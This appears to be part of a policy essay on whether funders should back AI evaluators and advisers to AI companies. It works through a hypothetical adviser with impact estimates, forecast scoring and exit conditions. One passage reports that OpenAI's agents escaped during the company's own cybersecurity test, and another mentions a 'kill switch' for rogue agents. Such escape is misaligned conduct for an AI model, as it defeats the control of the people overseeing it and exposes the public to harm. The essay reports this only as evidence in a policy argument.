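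Commenters on Guthmann's *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026) add that tests give companies targets to compete over and help them learn to build stronger models. One doubted that bad results would do much good, because companies had released models even after finding that they might be close to dangerous thresholds. If so, an ignored evaluator could do the most harm, since the company would use the evaluator's tests to improve the model but disregard its warnings.

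This objection applies mainly to tests of general ability. A private report on a flaw in a company's filters gives investors no reason to put in more money and does little to make the next model more capable. *Measuring is not enough anymore* makes a similar distinction and praises METR's work on whether people can monitor AI agents. A funder could accept the argument about the graph and still pay METR to test safeguards.

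In April 2026, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum also disagreed about whether preventing small disasters might make large ones more likely. An employee of SecureBio thought it very important for companies to know how dangerous their models are, and believed AISI's tests had been critical to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview. A critic replied that if Anthropic had released the model and criminals had used it to attack a bank and a government, the public might have demanded limits on AI while there was still time. The critic thought good testing could delay the reaction that would do the most to prevent catastrophe, but was only about 51% confident of this.

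That summer's events give some evidence of how governments react to such a shock. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California's governor signed two AI safety bills and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. State attorneys general urged Congress to act. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, and the companies signed only a voluntary accord with him. The shock led to new rules in California, but not to any binding federal limit in the following months.

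OpenAI's agents escaped during one of the company's own cybersecurity tests, without any adviser having to keep quiet, so testing can produce warnings as well as prevent them. Withholding a finding about a dangerous model is a poor strategy for an adviser, because it would expose people to a fairly predictable harm in the hope of a political reaction that might not come or might lead to bad laws. The critic's argument is a better reason to publish alarming findings than to stop looking for them.

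### An assessment that a funder could run

A funder can reduce most of these uncertainties by collecting evidence from the start. For example, a hypothetical adviser called Causeway costs $900,000 a year and advises one AI company. The funder measures results in units, each equal to the harm it could avert by spending $100,000 elsewhere. Causeway must therefore avert at least nine units a year to be worth funding.

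Before Causeway gives advice on a decision, the company writes down what it intends to do and gives the dated note to a reviewer. Causeway then logs each recommendation with its estimates of the benefit and the chance that the company will adopt it. The company records its answer and reasons.

During the first year, Causeway makes 12 recommendations. The company rejects five and adopts seven, but the notes show that it had already planned four of those. The funder gives Causeway no credit for the four. For the other three, the reviewer separately asks company staff, without Causeway present, how likely they would have been to do the same thing anyway. On the most important one, three employees say 10%, 20% and 30%, and the reviewer uses the average. The impact formula then gives these results:

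| Recommendation | Chance of adoption without advice | Chance the company keeps it | Units averted if kept | Causeway's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test filters against new attacks | 70% | 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| Release no model past a threshold until its weights are secure | 20% | 25% | 40 | 8.0 |
| Report test results more clearly | 50% | 100% | 2 | 1.0 |

The total is 11.7 units. But the company has cited Causeway's work while lobbying against a bill. The reviewer estimates that this lowered the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point and that the bill would have averted 150 units, so 1.5 units are subtracted from the total. Causeway's net impact is 10.2 units, slightly more than the nine the money would have achieved elsewhere.

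This result depends heavily on what the staff said about the security rule. If the chance that the company would have adopted the rule anyway was above 32%, Causeway's net impact would fall below nine. The funder should therefore ask for evidence beyond the interviews, such as old budgets and draft plans.

The reviewer needs to see the complete file, including the rejected advice, under a confidentiality agreement, and should be free to publish the totals. This would go further than the private case studies that FRI shares with its funders. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes work on how independent parties could review whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and the reviewer could use similar methods. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay for assessments through a common fund, which could also pay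 the reviewer. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum set up the fund, so the companies would need to give up control over whom it hired.

The company's lawyers may object to keeping such a file. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve any "recommendations relating to additional safeguards" for its tests. A log of rejected advice could therefore become evidence against the company in court, and a confidentiality agreement might not prevent that. This risk gives the company a reason to take each recommendation seriously, but also a reason to ask for advice by telephone to avoid creating a written record. If the company refuses to keep one, the funder should lower its estimate of what Causeway can achieve there.

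### Scoring the forecasts

Causeway also makes 40 forecasts that the funder can check within the year, and the company writes down its own probabilities before seeing Causeway's. The reviewer calculates a Brier score for each side, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Causeway gave 70% to something that happened and the company gave 40%, their squared errors on that question are 0.09 and 0.36. Over all 40 questions, Causeway averages 0.16 and the company 0.21, while a simple rule that extends current trends averages 0.18. Causeway has probably added something beyond what the company could get from its own forecasts or the trend rule, although a gap this small on 40 questions could be luck.

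Some forecasts are about events too distant to help a funder renewing a grant next year. The pilot that METR ran with FRI, for example, asked about faster AI progress by 2029. But the forecasters also agreed that improvements made after a model's initial training were the part of progress most likely to accelerate rapidly, and that growth in physical computing power probably would not accelerate much. A funder could ask for yearly forecasts of each part and score those.

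### When to quit

The funder, Causeway and the company agree at the start that Causeway will leave if any of these things happens:

- The company twice refuses to record its plans before receiving advice.
- It misrepresents Causeway's findings in public and doesn't correct them within 30 days.
- The reviewer expects Causeway's net impact over the coming year to be below nine units.
- The company tries to stop Causeway from saying publicly that it has left, and why.

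In the second year, the company drops the security rule just before a model reaches the threshold. The funder has good reason to think worse of the company, but little reason to think worse of Causeway, which had given the rule only a 25% chance of surviving.

The 25% chance that the company would keep a costly rule was a weighted average of two possibilities. Causeway had thought there was a 25% chance that the company was serious about safety and would keep such a rule 70% of the time, and a 75% chance that it was not serious and would keep one only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the company's decision to drop the security rule lowers the chance that it is serious to 10%, and the chance that it would keep another costly rule to 16%. If Causeway won a similar set of changes next year, its expected net impact would be about 7.3 units, below the limit of nine.

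Causeway should therefore leave the company, but the funder should not necessarily stop funding Causeway. At a company with a 50% chance of keeping burdensome rules, the same three recommendations would avert nearly 20 units, before accounting for any damage to credibility.

Causeway's staff may want to stay anyway. They will have friends at the company and access that few outsiders get, and each new model will seem too important to miss. They may also fear that a more compliant adviser will replace them. This can be a good reason to stay. The reviewer should include it in the estimate by asking what the replacement would do, but should not let Causeway use it to override the limit. If Causeway leaves, it should publish its reasons, so that the company can no longer use its name to reassure people and the next adviser knows what to expect.
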